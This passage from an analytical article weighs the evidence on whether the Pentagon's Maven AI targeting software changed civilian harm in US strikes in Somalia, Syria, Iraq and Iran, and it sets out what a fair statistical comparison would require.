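The last row follows from the first two. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 additional deaths come from the higher average per strike, so about two-thirds of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. The number of harmful strikes would have stayed level only if the share of strikes that harmed civilians had fallen from 1 in 7 to about 1 in 17, but that share apparently rose.

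Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they are only weak evidence that Maven made targeting worse. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying harm rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Shabibi does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the rise, and writes that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes significant conclusions nearly impossible.

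The comparison probably includes some weaker allegations. Its two periods cover four years and add up to at least 104 deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The minimum for four years can't be higher than the minimum for the whole campaign unless the comparison uses a looser standard. Airwars puts the total of all alleged civilian deaths at 244 to 407.

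### Looser rules, better reporting or city fighting

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians.

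Later years offer a rough test of this explanation. The military kept Maven and expanded it under President Biden, but US forces made only 51 strikes in Somalia during his four years, compared with 63 in 2019 alone, according to figures in Common Dreams. Trump lifted restrictions again after returning to office, and *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports a total of 124 strikes for 2025. The number of strikes therefore followed the president's policy much more closely than the presence of the software. Maven may still have contributed, because a commander with permission to attack more targets also has to find them.

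Another possible cause is a general lax attitude among US forces towards Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the introduction of Maven, told Katrina Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that mistakes carried less operational risk there. If that is right, the same attitude could explain both why the programme tried out its software there and why so many civilians died.

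Better reporting could raise the recorded toll even if no more people died. When Airwars first published its Somalia record, it listed 40 percent more declared US actions than earlier estimates, because it included more ground operations and used newly released documents. Its minimum for civilian deaths was 71, while an earlier count by another organisation had a minimum of ten. If Airwars used the same method for the years before and after 2017, a change of method can't explain the later rise, but local journalists may have paid more attention as the campaign grew. Better reporting is unlikely to explain most of the increase in strikes, because there were 63 in 2019 alone, more than the 48 that Common Dreams gives for President Obama's eight years.

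Dense urban fighting probably matters little in Somalia, where US forces fought no battle like the one for Raqqa, but it matters a great deal in Syria. Airwars estimates that coalition attacks there killed at least 641 civilians in 2016 and at least 2,786 in 2017, largely because of the campaign to capture Raqqa. That rise came before Maven arrived. A comparison of 2017 with 2018 in Syria would start with a year of siege warfare, so a fall caused by the end of the battle might look like an effect of Maven.

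### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar told Airwars that he had to identify the remains and that the family needed two days to gather them.

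Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The Pentagon eventually acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, and in January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) argues that this may be the first time any military has acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. It is uncertain whether AI assisted the strike, because Central Command gave two different answers about AI.

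It first told Airwars and The Independent that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". It then said it had no way of knowing whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never checked for AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

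Even a complete record might not show that AI was at fault. If Maven picked out the car and it was a genuine target, al-Rawi's death would be collateral damage, and the failure would be that nobody saw him or that somebody accepted the risk. If the car was ordinary, his death would be the result of a misidentification, possibly by the software. Investigators would need to know what Maven's output was, who had checked it and what the crew could see. Without that, they couldn't tell whether a better program, a second look or a smaller weapon would have saved him.

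### The Pentagon's count for 2025

The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by US military operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The count excludes everyone killed in American air strikes on boats in the Caribbean Sea and the Pacific Ocean.

The count of 153 is best treated as a minimum, because earlier official counts were far below those of outside monitors. In Somalia, US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths, while Airwars puts the minimum at 91. For Iraq and Syria, the Pentagon had acknowledged fewer than 1,300 deaths by March 2019, while Airwars estimated more than 7,700, according to The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1600 Civilians* (2019). Outside monitors can also be wrong, since they often depend on local reports they can't verify in person.

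The official figures have become harder to check. In 2025, US Africa Command stopped giving casualty estimates for its strikes, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026). DeCamp also cites a *Guardian* investigation that found that US strikes on Jamaame, Somalia, in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children.

A yearly total is also a poor measure of whether targeting has become more accurate, because it omits the number of attacks and one disaster can dominate it. The strike on the school in Minab killed 156 civilians by O'Connor's figure, slightly more than the Pentagon's total for all of 2025. Yet if each of the 13,000 targets in Iran counts as one attack, that strike adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the harm rate. A force could therefore report a very low harm rate for a campaign in which it destroyed a school with children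 inside.

### The case that precision has reduced harm

The argument that better technology protects civilians is most convincing for guided bombs. If each bomb has a probability p of hitting its target, the number needed for a probability P of at least one hit is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a force wants a 90 percent chance of destroying a building. It needs 45 unguided bombs if each has a 5 percent chance of hitting, but only one guided bomb if that bomb has a 90 percent chance. These percentages are invented, but they show why replacing unguided bombs can spare many people near the target. The number of targets would have to rise enormously to cancel out such a gain, though the gain disappears when the force misidentifies a target.

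The coalition against ISIS called its campaign "the most precise in history". Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria* quotes that claim alongside its own estimate of 8,220 to 13,294 civilian deaths. The coalition made 34,790 strikes, so the estimate is equivalent to 0.24 to 0.38 civilian deaths per strike. That rate could be lower than in earlier air wars, even though thousands died. Testing the coalition's claim would require counts from those wars made by the same method.

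For targeting as a whole, some of the best figures in favour also come from Somalia. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, which reports Airwars' data, gives 67 actions and at least 59 alleged civilian deaths under Presidents Bush and Obama, and 276 actions and at least 134 alleged deaths in Trump's first term. The minimum number of deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49, a factor of 1.8, but the number of actions rose by a factor of 4.1, so deaths more than doubled. The invented example shows the same pattern.

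The longer baseline reverses the result of Shabibi's comparison, in which deaths per strike rose. Neither result can be confidently attributed to Maven. Trump's first term includes most of 2017, before the software arrived, and the actions include ground raids as well as air strikes. Secret strikes that harmed nobody were also less likely to be recorded in the early years, which would make the earlier average too high.

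Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its published reply includes no figures. Better evidence exists that AI can deliver useful information quickly. The Washington Institute reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit in the Iran war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Those warnings protected aircrews, but with correct data a similar system could also warn them that a target is a school. The best-documented fall in civilian harm, in Afghanistan after 2009, followed new orders and training, not automation.

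### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of attacks with and without AI has to include those that harmed nobody, because casualty files alone can't show how often attacks go wrong. Investigators would also have to look for harm in the same way after every attack, or after a random sample. If they visited more of the sites where AI had been used, they would find more dead civilians there even if both kinds of attack were equally dangerous.

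The military would then need to record what AI did in each attack, not just whether it was used, because Maven may have found the target, ranked it, suggested the weapon or merely displayed a map. The record should include the software's version and output, and what people changed. This seems feasible, since Whitworth said that his agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If strike records included that label, Central Command could answer the question it could not answer about al-Rawi.

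The attacks also have to be similar in other respects. For example, a force might use AI mainly in cities, where attacks are more dangerous to civilians. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Harmful attacks without AI | Harmful attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 16 of 800 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Cities | 20 of 200 (10%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| All attacks | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) |

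The attacks with AI have a lower harm rate in both places but a higher one overall, because most of them are in cities. The opposite can happen if a force uses AI mainly against isolated bases. Analysts should therefore compare attacks with the same kind of target, surroundings and weapon, under the same rules, and with similar time for planning.

Matching compares individual attacks and ignores how many there are. If software leads a force to attack targets it would otherwise have left alone, the harm from those extra attacks is also an effect of the software. The military should therefore publish total harm and the number of attacks alongside the matched rates. Harm also includes more than deaths, and Morais Figueiredo and Lewis recommend tracking damage to infrastructure and its later effects, such as the loss of water, electricity or health care.

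A useful comparison also needs many attacks. Analysts would need about 900 attacks with AI and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 5 to 2.5 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Somalia had 217 strikes in the two periods together. The campaign in Iran was large enough, but if Maven supported nearly all of it, there would be few attacks without AI for comparison.

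That problem is growing. More than 100,000 people in the US military now use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so commanders will soon have hardly any attacks without it to compare with. They could still compare versions of the system. For example, the military could give a new civilian-warning feature to a randomly chosen half of its targeting teams a few months before the rest, and compare the two halves on both civilian harm and the number of attacks.
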